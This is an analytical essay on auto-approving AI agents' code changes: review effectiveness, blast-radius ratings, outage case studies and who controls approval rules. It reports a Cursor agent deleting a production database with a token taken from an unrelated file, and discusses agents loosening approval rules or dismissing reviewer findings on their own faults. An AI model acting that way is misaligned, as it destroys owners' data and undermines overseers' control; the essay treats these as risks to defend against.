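Brodzinski's *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* is more pessimistic and claims that reviewers now catch fewer bugs. It compares two similar projects at Lunar Logic, a software company. One team used AI mainly for autocomplete, while the other had Claude write all the code. The average pull request was 232 lines for the first team and 817 for the second, and the medians were 66 and 210. Brodzinski cites an older study by SmartBear and Cisco, in which reviewers found the most defects per thousand lines when they had fewer than 200 lines to read.

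Brodzinski measured the size of pull requests and inferred the missed bugs from the older study. The inference is reasonable, but two projects are too few to show how common the growth is. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew only from 35 lines to 61, still well below 200. If the inference is right, human approval is becoming less effective as agents write longer changes. That weakens the argument for relying on human approval, but it doesn't make unreviewed changes safer. Ona's limit of 1,000 lines looks generous compared with 200.

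### Where the saved attention goes

Vercel has the only direct figures on whether reviewers use the saved time to catch more faults in risky changes. Its reviewers went from reviewing 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, based on 261 high-risk pull requests.

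That large increase may have come partly from the warning the classifier had begun posting on every high-risk pull request, which could have prompted reviewers to mention security. Vercel doesn't report how many of the concerns turned out to be real. Superficial approvals of high-risk changes barely declined, from 12.4% to 11.9%, even though reviewers had less than half as much to review. Perhaps some reviewers approve quickly out of habit, however much time they have.

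### Harms that reverts miss

Reverts are easy to count, but engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best remedy. For example, an agent might change how an online shop rounds sales tax and leave each order a penny short. If nobody noticed until the accountants closed the year, hundreds of other changes would depend on the new code by then, so an engineer would write a correction instead of reverting. The original change would count as a success in all of these companies' figures.

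Agents may make the revert rate an even worse measure of faults. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, engineers have less reason to undo the original change. People are also less likely to notice a fault when fewer of them read the code. The revert rate could therefore fall while the code gets worse.

He et al. found a pattern that might fit this. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers' bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6 times since they adopted AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. The data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

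They also checked whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-written changes. In the seven days after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the difference is mostly due to developers being busier. The test is rough because it counts bug fixes anywhere in the codebase, including in files the original change didn't touch.

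Incident counts have similar gaps. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautionary. They also note that review spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. They think Meta isn't losing much of this benefit yet, but say that may change as automation expands. A team that has stopped reading its own code may take longer to fix an outage, and nobody would connect the delay to reviews skipped earlier.

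### A trial that would settle the question

A randomised trial would give a much clearer answer. A company's software would classify agent-made changes as usual, then randomly choose which of those that qualified for auto-approval also needed a person's approval. Both groups would go through the same tests, AI review and staged release. Random assignment would spread the tricky changes evenly between the groups, so human approval would explain any difference in faults too large to be luck.

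Some authors would ask for a review anyway, as they did for 43% of low-risk pull requests at Vercel. The company should still count those changes in the group the computer assigned them to. If it moved them to the reviewed group, that group would have more of the changes that worried their authors, and the selection bias would return. But if many authors asked for reviews, the two groups would receive similar treatment and the trial would underestimate the effect of human approval.

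Reviewers would need to see the trial's changes in their ordinary queue, without a label. They may skim a change if they know that software has already approved it, or read it more carefully than usual if they know that someone is studying them.

The company would count reverts and incidents, and trace later bug fixes and security problems back to the changes that caused them. A few months after the merges, engineers who didn't know which changes had received human approval could inspect a random sample from each group. They might find faults like the missing penny before the accountants did.

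The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two fault rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many changes:

```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Detecting an increase in reverts from 0.4% to 0.8% would take about 5,800 changes in each group. A trial in Vercel's largest codebase would last more than six months, even if every pull request qualified. Incidents are much rarer than reverts. If Meta's auto-approved diffs cause one incident per 30,000, as estimated above, detecting a doubling would take about 700,000 diffs in each group. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviews a day, with about 60% approved, Meta could finish in roughly three months.

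Assigning individual changes at random would still miss any benefit from the time reviewers save, because the same people would review both the trial's changes and the risky ones. To measure that benefit, a company would have to assign whole teams at random and compare all their faults, including those in high-risk changes, and only a very large company has enough teams to do this.

A smaller company could learn a lot without letting any change skip review. For a few months, people would review everything while the software recorded which changes it would have approved. The company would then count the real faults that reviewers had pointed out in those changes. These would be faults that the software missed and a person caught, although later checks might have stopped some of them. Vercel may already have the data for a small version of this study, because its classifier labelled pull requests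 for about three weeks while people still had to approve all of them.

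## Whether blast radius can be judged before a change runs

A fault count gives equal weight to a misspelt button and an outage that stops every customer from paying. A company could accept a few more faults from its agents if it knew each one would do little harm. To know that, it would have to judge a change's blast radius before the change runs, and experienced engineers have sometimes got this badly wrong.

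### How likely and how bad

The harm to expect from a change depends on more than its chance of failing:

```
expected harm = probability of failure
              × users or systems affected
              × time until recovery
```

Suppose one change has a 1% chance of breaking an internal tool with 200 users for 10 minutes. Its expected harm is 20 user-minutes (0.01 × 200 × 10). Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the login page for 10 million customers for an hour, so its expected harm is 60,000 user-minutes (0.0001 × 10,000,000 × 60). The login change is 100 times less likely to fail, but its expected harm is 3,000 times greater.

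The formula doesn't work for damage that can't be undone, because the recovery time is infinite. A company therefore has to check separately whether a change could destroy something irreplaceable or reveal information that can't be made secret again. A low probability of failure isn't enough to let such a change skip approval.

A risk score trained on past incidents mostly estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, not how large the incident would be. Abreu and colleagues trained Meta's Diff Risk Score on yes-or-no labels, so a pricing error and a company-wide outage could count the same. The score does take some account of harm, since minor faults don't count as incidents and one input is whether a file belongs to a highly critical service.

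Meta accounted for the size of the harm partly by varying its code freezes with the calendar, holding back the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends and the riskiest 50% at the busiest times. This doesn't help distinguish between two diffs landing at the same time, one of which could affect a thousand people and the other a billion.

### Outages that began with routine changes

The operators in the next three cases don't attribute any of the outages to an AI agent. The cases are still relevant because a setting that a system can't handle will cause a failure whether a person or an agent changed it.

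CrowdStrike regularly updates the security program on its customers' computers with new descriptions of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these updates failed on 19 July 2024. The descriptions had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm in tests and earlier updates because they accepted anything in the last field. The 19 July update required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist.

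Because the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. More than 8 million Windows systems got stuck restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The CrowdStrike update would have looked like a good candidate for advance approval. The company classifies such content as configuration data, not code, its automatic validator had passed the update, and several earlier updates of the same type had worked. But those earlier updates were weak evidence that this one was safe, because none of them had used the last field.

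Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two global outages within three weeks in late 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces the one on 18 November to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file for detecting bots, and Cloudflare sent a fresh copy to every machine in its network every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200, and the software that read it failed.

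Most of the disruption lasted from 11:28 to 14:30 UTC, though Cloudflare's later resilience plan puts it at about two hours and ten minutes, so the time in the formula can be uncertain even after an incident. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. They were updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The gradual rollout of the permissions change made the fault harder to diagnose and did not slow the spread of the bad file.

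On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so engineers switched the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) says the tool "had no effect on customer traffic", and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But nobody had used that switch on a rule of this type before, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The setting reached the entire network within seconds, and websites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

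Here the engineers had considered the effect on customers and expected none. They used the slow, careful process for the change that looked risky, but the other change caused the outage.

### An agent deletes a production database

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he runs, which provides booking software to car-rental companies. A Cursor agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The agent sent Railway one command, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

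The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records and emails.

Crane published his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, reports that the company recovered it. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and the volume's ordinary backups had only appeared to be gone. Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. The loss was therefore temporary, but for more than 30 hours neither company could be sure of that.

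Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no idea it could delete a database. He complains that Railway didn't let customers restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Both may be right, because most of the levels Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, such as in a single project, and not which commands it can send. A token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete production data.

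When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, though the mistake is plausible. Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius" and often don't know the difference between production and staging. Railway has a reason to emphasise the agent's role, but letting an agent rate the blast radius of its own commands would be unwise regardless.

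The danger was documented, however. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quotes the documentation for the same command to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A rule based on the command could have stopped it, but a rule based on the task would have classified the change as routine work in staging.

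### What people could have known beforehand

Companies often judge a change's risk by the number of lines or files in it. Size helps somewhat to predict failure, since a longer change has more places for a mistake, but it is a poor guide to blast radius. CrowdStrike's update added two descriptions, and Cloudflare's engineers switched off one tool. A limit such as Ona's 1,000 lines would not stop changes like these.

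Protected paths, which are folders where every change needs a person's approval, can also miss a change made elsewhere that causes the protected system to fail. Before the November outage, Cloudflare could have protected all its bot-detection code and still missed the change that caused it, because the engineers were editing database permissions.

In each case, the exact mechanism was hard to foresee, but people could have known some of the conditions that made it so damaging.

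| Case | Hard to foresee | Possible to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The program supplied one value too few | The update went out without a staged release, to a program running in the kernel |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | New permissions would duplicate rows in a file | The file went to every machine within minutes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off a test tool would trigger an old bug | The setting reached the whole network in seconds, and this use of the switch was new |
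| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent would take a token from an unrelated file | The token gave access to the whole account, and the command deleted data permanently |

A reviewer is therefore more likely to judge correctly the worst a change could do than to predict how it might fail. They can ask how far and how fast it would spread if it went wrong in a way nobody had foreseen. This is easier with hindsight. Cloudflare sent many harmless settings through the same fast system, and if every one had needed careful review, people would soon have stopped reading them.

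### Five dimensions and a rule for combining them

These cases suggest five things to rate, and an organisation can set its own limits for each. "Low" always means low risk.

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wording, appearance or a small internal tool | Part of one service that customers use | Most customers, or a system that other services depend on |
| Reversibility | Restoring the old version fixes everything in minutes | Repair takes hours or manual work | Some of the loss is permanent |
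| Speed of detection | An automatic check finds the fault in minutes | Somebody notices within a day | The fault could go unnoticed for weeks |
| Privileges | Can edit only content | Can alter one live service | Can delete data, change permissions or alter shared infrastructure |
| Novelty | The same operation has often run in the same place with similar values | A familiar operation has a new target or new values | Nobody has done this here before |

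Software could approve changes rated low, and those rated medium if they go out in stages with automatic rollback. A person would decide on changes rated high before they run. If the rating for a dimension is unknown, it should count as high until somebody finds out.

A change's worst rating, not its average, should set its class. Suppose an agent wants to delete one customer's old invoices, which have no backup, and the change scores 1 (low) on four dimensions and 3 (high) on reversibility. The average is 1.4, which rounds to low, even though the invoices would be permanently lost. Adding five more questions that all scored 1 would lower the average to 1.2 without making the deletion any safer.

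A reasonable objection to the worst-rating rule is that it ignores how a very small reach can make up for a slow repair, since the formula multiplies its terms. As a result, some harmless changes will go to a person. That is probably worth accepting, because a low rating is only an estimate. Cloudflare's engineers thought their test tool had no reach at all, and averaging that mistake with the other answers would have made the change look safer.

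Unblocked's *Risk scoring on pull requests shows you where to look* describes a commercial tool that works like Virginia Tech's questionnaire. Each policy that matches a pull request sets a minimum risk level, and lower matches can't reduce it. This method can rate a change too high. The company's policy gave the highest rating to any database change that used the command "ALTER", so it flagged a change that only added an optional column. The policy needed more precise wording, since adding a column and deleting one can begin with the same command.

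### Four agent-made changes

Consider four changes that an agent might submit:

- It replaces a product's old name with the new one in 900 lines of customer help pages, and software confirms that nothing else changed.
- It edits two lines so that all customers' requests go to a different data centre, with immediate effect everywhere.
- It renews the certificate that proves a website's identity to browsers. It does this 30 days before the old one expires, on one server at a time, with a tool that can't do anything else.
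- It deletes a database column that the company's code no longer seems to use.

| Dimension | Help pages | Routing | Certificate | Column deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Reversibility | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Speed of detection | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Privileges | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Novelty | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Class** | **Low** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** |

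A limit of 500 lines would stop the help-page edit and let the other three through, which is almost the reverse of what the company needs. But documentation isn't always low-risk. A mistake in the instructions that engineers follow during an outage could spread to live systems. In one of the Amazon incidents, an engineer followed advice drawn from an outdated wiki.

The routing change gets a medium rating for reversibility because putting the old lines back may not restore everything. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes such a case. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their blocks of internet addresses to other networks so that traffic can reach them. A new clean-up task was supposed to remove only the blocks that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Its request left one value empty, so the system returned every block, and the task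 started deleting them all.

In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it. Stopping the task prevented further deletions but didn't bring the blocks back. Cloudflare restored about 800 within two hours, but the other 300 had lost their settings too, and engineers had to restore them by hand. They finished about five hours after the first withdrawals. (Cloudflare gives a total of 6 hours 7 minutes, which doesn't match its own timeline.)

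The certificate renewal is rated no higher than medium because of how the agent carries it out. If the agent waited until the last day and replaced the certificate on every server at once, a mistake could lock out all the site's visitors with no valid certificate to go back to. The rating therefore has to cover how the agent rolls out a change as well as the change itself.

For the deleted column, reach is high because the code may not show everything that uses the data. The finance team might have a quarterly report that reads the column, and nobody would notice the problem until the report next ran. It is safer to rename the column first and wait until every such report has run. Anything that still needs the column will then fail while the data still exists, and somebody can change the name back. A person should still approve the final deletion.

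### Limiting the harm instead of predicting it

After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare focused mostly on limiting the damage from changes that go wrong, regardless of how risky they seemed beforehand. It already released new software in stages with automatic rollback, but it hadn't done this for changes to settings.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system that releases most internal settings in stages, watches for errors and reverses a bad change automatically. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it continues with the last good one. Cloudflare estimates that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The reasoning is sound for a fault that causes errors immediately. CrowdStrike also now sends its updates to successively larger groups of computers.

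If Cloudflare had sent the December setting to 1% of its network and reversed it after five minutes, the outage would have had one hundredth of the reach and one fifth of the duration. By the formula, the harm would have been about 500 times smaller, even if the engineers had been just as wrong about the testing tool.

Narrow permissions limit the damage in the same way. A token that could only edit domains would have protected PocketOS even if the agent had made the same decision. Limits on quantity help too. Cloudflare plans to halt any process that withdraws addresses too quickly or too widely. In February, its task withdrew an average of about 22 address blocks a minute, so a total limit of 50 blocks would have stopped it in under three minutes.

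Gradual rollout delays changes, which matters most for security. Cloudflare refreshed its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, and CrowdStrike sent its updates out quickly for much the same reason. Gradual rollout also exposes some customers to a faulty change before others. Cloudflare often starts with customers on its free plan, so they bear more of the risk than paying customers.

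Agents make the observation period after each release harder to manage. If each release needs six hours of observation and only one can run at a time, a system can take four releases a day. An organisation can overlap releases, as Cloudflare does with one service that had more than 50 deployments in a week. But when errors appear during five overlapping releases, the software may not be able to identify which one to reverse. It could reverse all five, unless one of them was an urgent security fix.

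### Changes that rollout and rollback can't protect

Rollback can't recall a payment or unsend an email, but a delay can help with deletions. Railway now waits 48 hours before it carries out any deletion, including one that an agent requests by command, so the customer can cancel it. This would have let Crane cancel the deletion, but it wouldn't help with the quarterly finance report, because nobody would notice the missing column in time.

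Some changes also can't be rolled out in stages. If all customers' records sit in one database table, deleting a column removes it for everyone at once.

Staged releases can miss faults that appear late. Before an outage in June 2025, Google had released new code region by region, but the faulty part didn't run until a later policy change triggered it (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025). That change contained blank fields and reached the whole world within seconds.

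In October 2025, a faulty configuration at Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites, also got through a staged release. Microsoft says the configuration passed every health check because the failure it caused was delayed. By the time the failure appeared, the configuration had also replaced the saved "last known good" copy that engineers would normally restore. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live, according to InfoQ (2025).

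Rare faults are easy to miss too. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 customers has about a 90% chance of including nobody affected (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Even if it did include someone, and the fault let them see another customer's invoices, a health check that counts errors and crashes wouldn't detect it, because the page would load normally.

Protections can also cause outages. Cloudflare's December failure came from a switch built to turn off misbehaving rules quickly, and the February clean-up task was part of its programme to make changes safer. An agent that edits a health check or rollback setting could weaken the protection for every later change, even if the edit itself causes no errors. A person should therefore approve those edits, even when they are one line long.

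## Who defines the classes and keeps them up to date

Whoever writes the rule for which changes need human review also decides which changes go through without it. They have to revisit that decision from time to time, because a rule can become unsafe without anyone editing it. The online shop's agent is allowed to run up to ten copies of the checkout service because each copy opens 20 database connections and the database accepts 250. If a new version opens 30 connections per copy, ten copies would need 300. The rule would still allow ten copies, and customers would start seeing errors.

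### Four candidates for the job

A company could give the job to a central change authority, to the platform team that runs its shared build and release tools, to the team that owns the service, or to its risk and compliance staff.

| Candidate | Knows best | Tends to miss | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central change authority | What other teams are changing, and past incidents across the company | How one particular service works | Refuse or delay, because people blame it for outages more than for waiting |
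| Platform team | How releases, permissions and rollbacks work | What the data means to the business | Widen the classes, because other teams complain to it about queues |
| Team that owns the service | Which parts of its code break easily | Harm to other teams' services | Widen the classes when a deadline is near |
| Risk and compliance staff | What auditors, regulators and contracts require | Whether an edit is technically dangerous | Accept a complete record as proof of a sound decision |

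The temptations are guesses based on each group's incentives, but Ona wrote a rule against one of them. Stark says engineers there can't classify their own changes because that would give them a reason to game the system. A team that writes the rules for its own service is in a similar position, since it decides in advance which of its changes count as low-risk.

Central review can also be too cautious. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to the agents themselves, warns that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that people bypass them in emergencies. It suggests that if an approver doesn't respond, software could approve a low-risk change automatically and send a riskier one to a backup approver. Automatic approval seems reasonable for a small wording change, but it would be dangerous for an edit to the approval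 rules, because someone could widen a class by waiting until the approver was away. AWS avoids this by putting edits to an agent's guardrails in the highest of its three risk tiers.

It is probably best to divide the work. The team that owns the service can propose a class, and the platform team can enforce it, but the person who approves it should gain nothing from changes being merged faster.

### What Ona, Vercel and Meta do

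At Ona, the platform team owns the classifier. Stark says the Head of Product Design and Engineering has to approve any edit to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the agent's review prompt. Approval for prompt edits matters because if someone changed "flag anything that affects logins" to "flag major changes to logins", the agent might approve many more changes even though the six criteria stayed the same.

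Naming one executive gives an auditor somebody to question. But the head of engineering presumably benefits when engineers ship faster, and Stark doesn't mention a separate approval from security or compliance staff.

Vercel involved its Head of Governance, Risk, and Compliance, Kacee Taylor, from the beginning. She helped the engineers build the risk framework, track how it performed and keep the company compliant with standards such as SOC 2, which auditors use to assess how a company protects its customers' data. Vercel argues that these standards require a consistent, documented process for changes and don't specifically require manual peer review.

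Ona treats a person's merge of a change as the approval, and Stark says this keeps the company compliant with SOC 2. Vercel says it stayed compliant while its agent merged changes with no human reviewer. If both are right, a human merge can satisfy an auditor but isn't always required, though neither company quotes an auditor.

Vercel also considers the classifier's written reasons better documentation than a bare click on "approve". They are more useful to an investigator, but a model can write a clear and detailed explanation for a wrong label. Compliance staff who check only that the explanation exists would miss the wrong label.

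Vercel introduced its classifier in three phases, starting with silent labels, then visible labels, then enforcement. In the visible phase, Vercel's agent posted the label and its reasons in a comment, with a link marked "Incorrect?" for engineers to report mistakes. Clicking the link notifies the team on Slack, and if the classifier was wrong, the team adds the pull request to its test cases. The link is worth keeping after launch because it lets people who know the code challenge a rule that another team owns.

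Vercel set its stop conditions at three times its usual rate of reverts or rollbacks. Its rollback limit of 7.2 a week implies a usual rate of 2.4, but Vercel also reports a previous average of 2.8, perhaps from a different period.

Counting rollbacks per week is a bigger problem. A team that merges twice as many changes of the same quality will have about twice as many rollbacks, so the limit could stop a system that works well. Rollbacks per hundred deployments would be a better measure.

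Meta lets each organisation within the company set its own thresholds. This makes sense where their risks differ, since a team with an internal dashboard can tolerate more faults than one that handles payments. But a fault in one organisation's code can break a service that another runs, and at least one organisation chose a threshold so loose that the risk score hardly matters. A company-wide minimum that local teams could only tighten would help.

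GitHub's controls for Copilot approvals partly work this way. According to GitHub's announcement, an enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and an organisation can do the same for its repositories. Repository administrators choose the file paths. A central team can therefore forbid approvals, but the announcement doesn't mention a way for the team to set protected paths for all repositories.

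Anthropic says that once the prerequisites for Claude Approvals are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into the default branch can turn the feature on. An owner of the company's Claude account can turn it off for the whole organisation, and it stays off even if somebody merges another policy. This makes it easy for a team to experiment, but the people responsible for risk might not hear about the experiment until it has started.

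### Protecting the rule file

An agent that can edit the rules for its own changes can get anything approved. The approval software should read the rules from the main branch, not from the proposed change. Otherwise an agent could loosen the rules and make a dangerous edit in the same pull request. Agents also shouldn't be able to alter the records that the rules depend on. They may propose an edit to the rules, but a person should always decide on it, even if it only adds one folder to a list.

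The table shows who controls the rules in five products.

| Product | Source of the rules | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Approvals | Policy file on the default branch | Anyone who can merge the file |
| Cursor | Policy files in the repository, ignoring any loosening in the pull request under review | Anyone who can merge the files |
| GitHub Copilot | Administrators' settings for permissions and paths, but the branch under review for custom instructions | Administrators for the settings, and possibly the change's author for the instructions |
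| GitLab | A separate project that holds security policies | Anyone who can merge or commit to that project |
| policy bot | Latest commit on the branch the change will join, or another repository | Anyone who can merge or commit there |

The strongest arrangement in the table keeps the rules in a separate project, as described in GitLab's *Merge request approval policies*. An agent with access only to the service's code can't change them. People normally edit the policy through a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, but an edit committed directly to the default branch also takes effect, within about ten minutes. The company has to block direct commits to that branch, or one person could change the rules without review.

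The open-source tool *policy bot* reads its policy file from the branch that a pull request targets, which may not be the main branch. If a company maintains last year's release on a separate branch, *policy bot* could approve changes to that release under last year's rules. The file can instead refer to a policy in another repository, which would let a central team keep one current version.

In Claude Approvals, a rule that covers every path also covers the policy file. If that rule lets Claude approve changes, the team should add a stricter rule for the file. Requiring one person's approval isn't enough if the author can be that person, so the stricter rule should require approval from someone who isn't an author. Anthropic notes that the check blocks a merge only if the team makes it mandatory in GitHub.

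Protecting the records is harder, because agents sometimes have a good reason to write to them. In cubic, an issue found by the AI reviewer stops blocking approval if someone, including a coding agent working on the pull request, replies that it is wrong. This saves time when the reviewer has made a mistake, but it also lets an agent that introduced a fault help get it approved. A safer rule would let agents dispute an issue but require a person to dismiss it.

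All of this depends on GitHub distinguishing people from agents, which Charlie Labs' *repo safety* warns it can't do when an agent uses a person's account. The company, which sells a coding agent, advises its customers to allow only people on the team that gives required reviews and not to let agents bypass the rules. An agent on an engineer's laptop may be using that engineer's login, so it also needs its own account with fewer rights.

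Protections can fail without anyone noticing. A GitHub rule can require a team to review changes to a folder, but if the rule's folder pattern doesn't match, GitHub requests no reviewers and reports no error, according to the setup guide from Honeydew, a data-software company. If an engineer renames the "payments" folder to "billing", it could lose its protection that day.

Central rules can have the same weakness. Hall's *Introducing Starter Policies in Platform Hub* describes a policy for the release tool Octopus that blocks a production deployment if the manual approval step is missing or skipped. The example policy applies only to environments named exactly "Production", so it would miss one named "Production-EU". A company can catch such gaps by regularly submitting a harmless change that the rules should refuse.

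### Promoting, demoting and expiring a class

A class needs a long track record before it can skip approval. If the fault rate were 0.1%, 3,000 changes in a row would be fault-free only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so it takes about 3,000 fault-free runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The table shows how long a class would need at 20 runs a week and at about 230, roughly the number of pull requests that skip review each week in Vercel's largest codebase.

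| Fault rate to rule out | Fault-free runs needed | At 20 a week | At 230 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 weeks | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 years | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 29 years | 2½ years |

If one fault occurs, showing that the fault rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. The calculation also assumes that people notice every fault. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean runs show that the rate is below about 0.2%, not 0.1%.

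Shorter tests are still useful for finding gross mistakes. VirtusLab's *Classification is fully algorithmic*, a guide from a software consultancy, recommends a 30-day dry run in which a senior engineer reviews the changes that software would have approved. Before that, it suggests checking 20 such changes at random from the past 60 days and tightening the criteria if more than 1–2% have problems. A sample of 20 is too small to measure a rate that low, because a single problem would be 5%, and if 2% of all the changes had problems, the sample would contain none about two thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

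A reasonable set of rules might ask for more evidence where the possible harm is greater:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Promotion | 300 clean runs over at least three months for a class with a low blast radius, or 3,000 over at least six months for a medium one; never for a high one |
| Widening | A new folder, region or higher limit starts its own record |
| Demotion | One serious incident, or three lesser faults in 500 runs of a class approved at 0.1%, suspends the class automatically |
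| Return | A person outside the team approves the correction, and people approve each run until the class has a new record |
| Expiry | The class lapses after a year, or after 90 days without use, unless somebody renews it |

The limit of three faults in 500 runs is a compromise. A class whose true fault rate is still 0.1% would reach it by chance in about 1.4% of batches of 500, and a class whose rate had risen to 1% would reach it in about 88%. Suspending a class after every minor fault would detect a rising fault rate sooner but would also suspend many sound classes. Meta is stricter about incidents, since a single one disqualifies a runbook until its 60-day record is clean again.

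Suspending a class should be much easier than restoring it. The on-call engineer should be able to suspend one without asking anybody. VirtusLab also wants any author or reviewer to be able to send a single change for human review even if it meets all the criteria for auto-approval.

An expiry date gives somebody a reason to check whether the assumptions behind a rule still hold. The shop's team could write "250 connections, 20 per copy" next to the limit of ten, so that whoever renewed the rule would know what to check. Software could also compare these figures with the live system every night, so the team wouldn't have to wait a year to learn that each copy now opened 30 connections.

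### Whether a record carries over to a new model

Ona treats a switch to another AI model as a material change to its policy, so the head of engineering has to approve it. AWS puts model changes in its highest risk tier, which requires approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Yet Stark also argues that governance matters more than the model, and writes, "Swap the model and the system still works." That may be true of the process, because changes still get a review and a person still merges them, but a new model could approve changes that the old one would have sent to a person.

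The successor agent may be better on average and still fail where its predecessor didn't. For example, it might understand the code better but also reorganise files that its predecessor left alone. The predecessor's 3,000 clean runs wouldn't be evidence about those edits.

A company can measure how much of the record is still relevant by giving the new model a few hundred past jobs. Suppose the new model makes the same edit as the old one in 95% of them. The old record is good evidence for those edits, but not for the other 5%. If 2% of the edits that differ contain faults, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall fault rate (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001), enough to about double the rate of a class approved at 0.1%. Reviewers can concentrate on the edits that differ, which takes much less time than checking everything again.

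A new reviewing model needs a different test. The company can run the old and new models on the same changes for a few weeks and look at those that the old one sent to a person but the new one would approve. If there are many, the class has become wider even though nobody edited the rules. Vercel collects misclassified pull requests as test cases, which would also show whether a new model repeats old mistakes. Every time Vercel deploys its classifier, it also tests whether three kinds of hidden instructions can trick the model, which has to pass all three tests.

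VirtusLab requires the same change to get the same class on every run, and advises checking this by scoring each change twice during the dry run. It proposes that the model answer set questions about the change and that fixed rules convert the answers into a class. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the class could still vary because the model might find a risk in one run and miss it in the next, which would change the answers the rules use.

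The strictest policy would count only runs by the current model. A class with 20 runs a week and a new model every three months would collect about 260 runs per model, enough to rule out a fault rate above about 1.2% but far too few to rule out one above 0.1%. Most classes would never have enough runs for a convincing record. For a class with few runs, a company therefore has to rely more on limits that hold whichever model is running, such as a tool that accepts only whole numbers from 3 to 10.

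### Targets for the share of changes approved automatically

Some companies want to measure progress by how many changes skip human approval. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval* recommends that at least 60% of a team's pull requests qualify as "Green" and merge automatically each week. A company starting from 20% might aim for 35% after 30 days, 50% after 60 days and 60% after 90 days. Teams that work on payments or security might aim for 40%, and the most advanced organisations aim for more than 80%.

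There is a decent case for a target. People rarely get blamed for requiring an unnecessary review, so without some pressure a cautious organisation may keep its classes too narrow for years. A low share can also reveal problems that a team can fix, such as missing tests or overly large pull requests. VirtusLab advises managers to find out why a team is below the target and help it, without penalising anyone. It also recommends checking the classifier's accuracy monthly and reviewing the policy annually.

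The 60% figure is harder to defend because VirtusLab gives no data to support it, describing it only as a balance between saving reviewers' time and keeping people involved in risky work. VirtusLab reports that the retailer Zalando, which based its classifier's rules on its own past incidents, automatically approves 33% of pull requests. Vercel reports 58% in one codebase. The right share depends on what a team's changes could damage, so there is no reason to expect one figure to suit most companies.

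A target can easily lead a team to widen its classes. VirtusLab warns against this and says a team with a low share of Green pull requests should improve its code instead of loosening the criteria. But the two are hard to separate in one of its own examples. In the guide to the target, a fictional team has only 28% Green pull requests, mainly because 60% of its changes touch authentication code. VirtusLab recommends moving part of that code to a lower risk category, which would make another 30–40% of the team's pull requests Green and bring the share to 58–68%, almost exactly on target.

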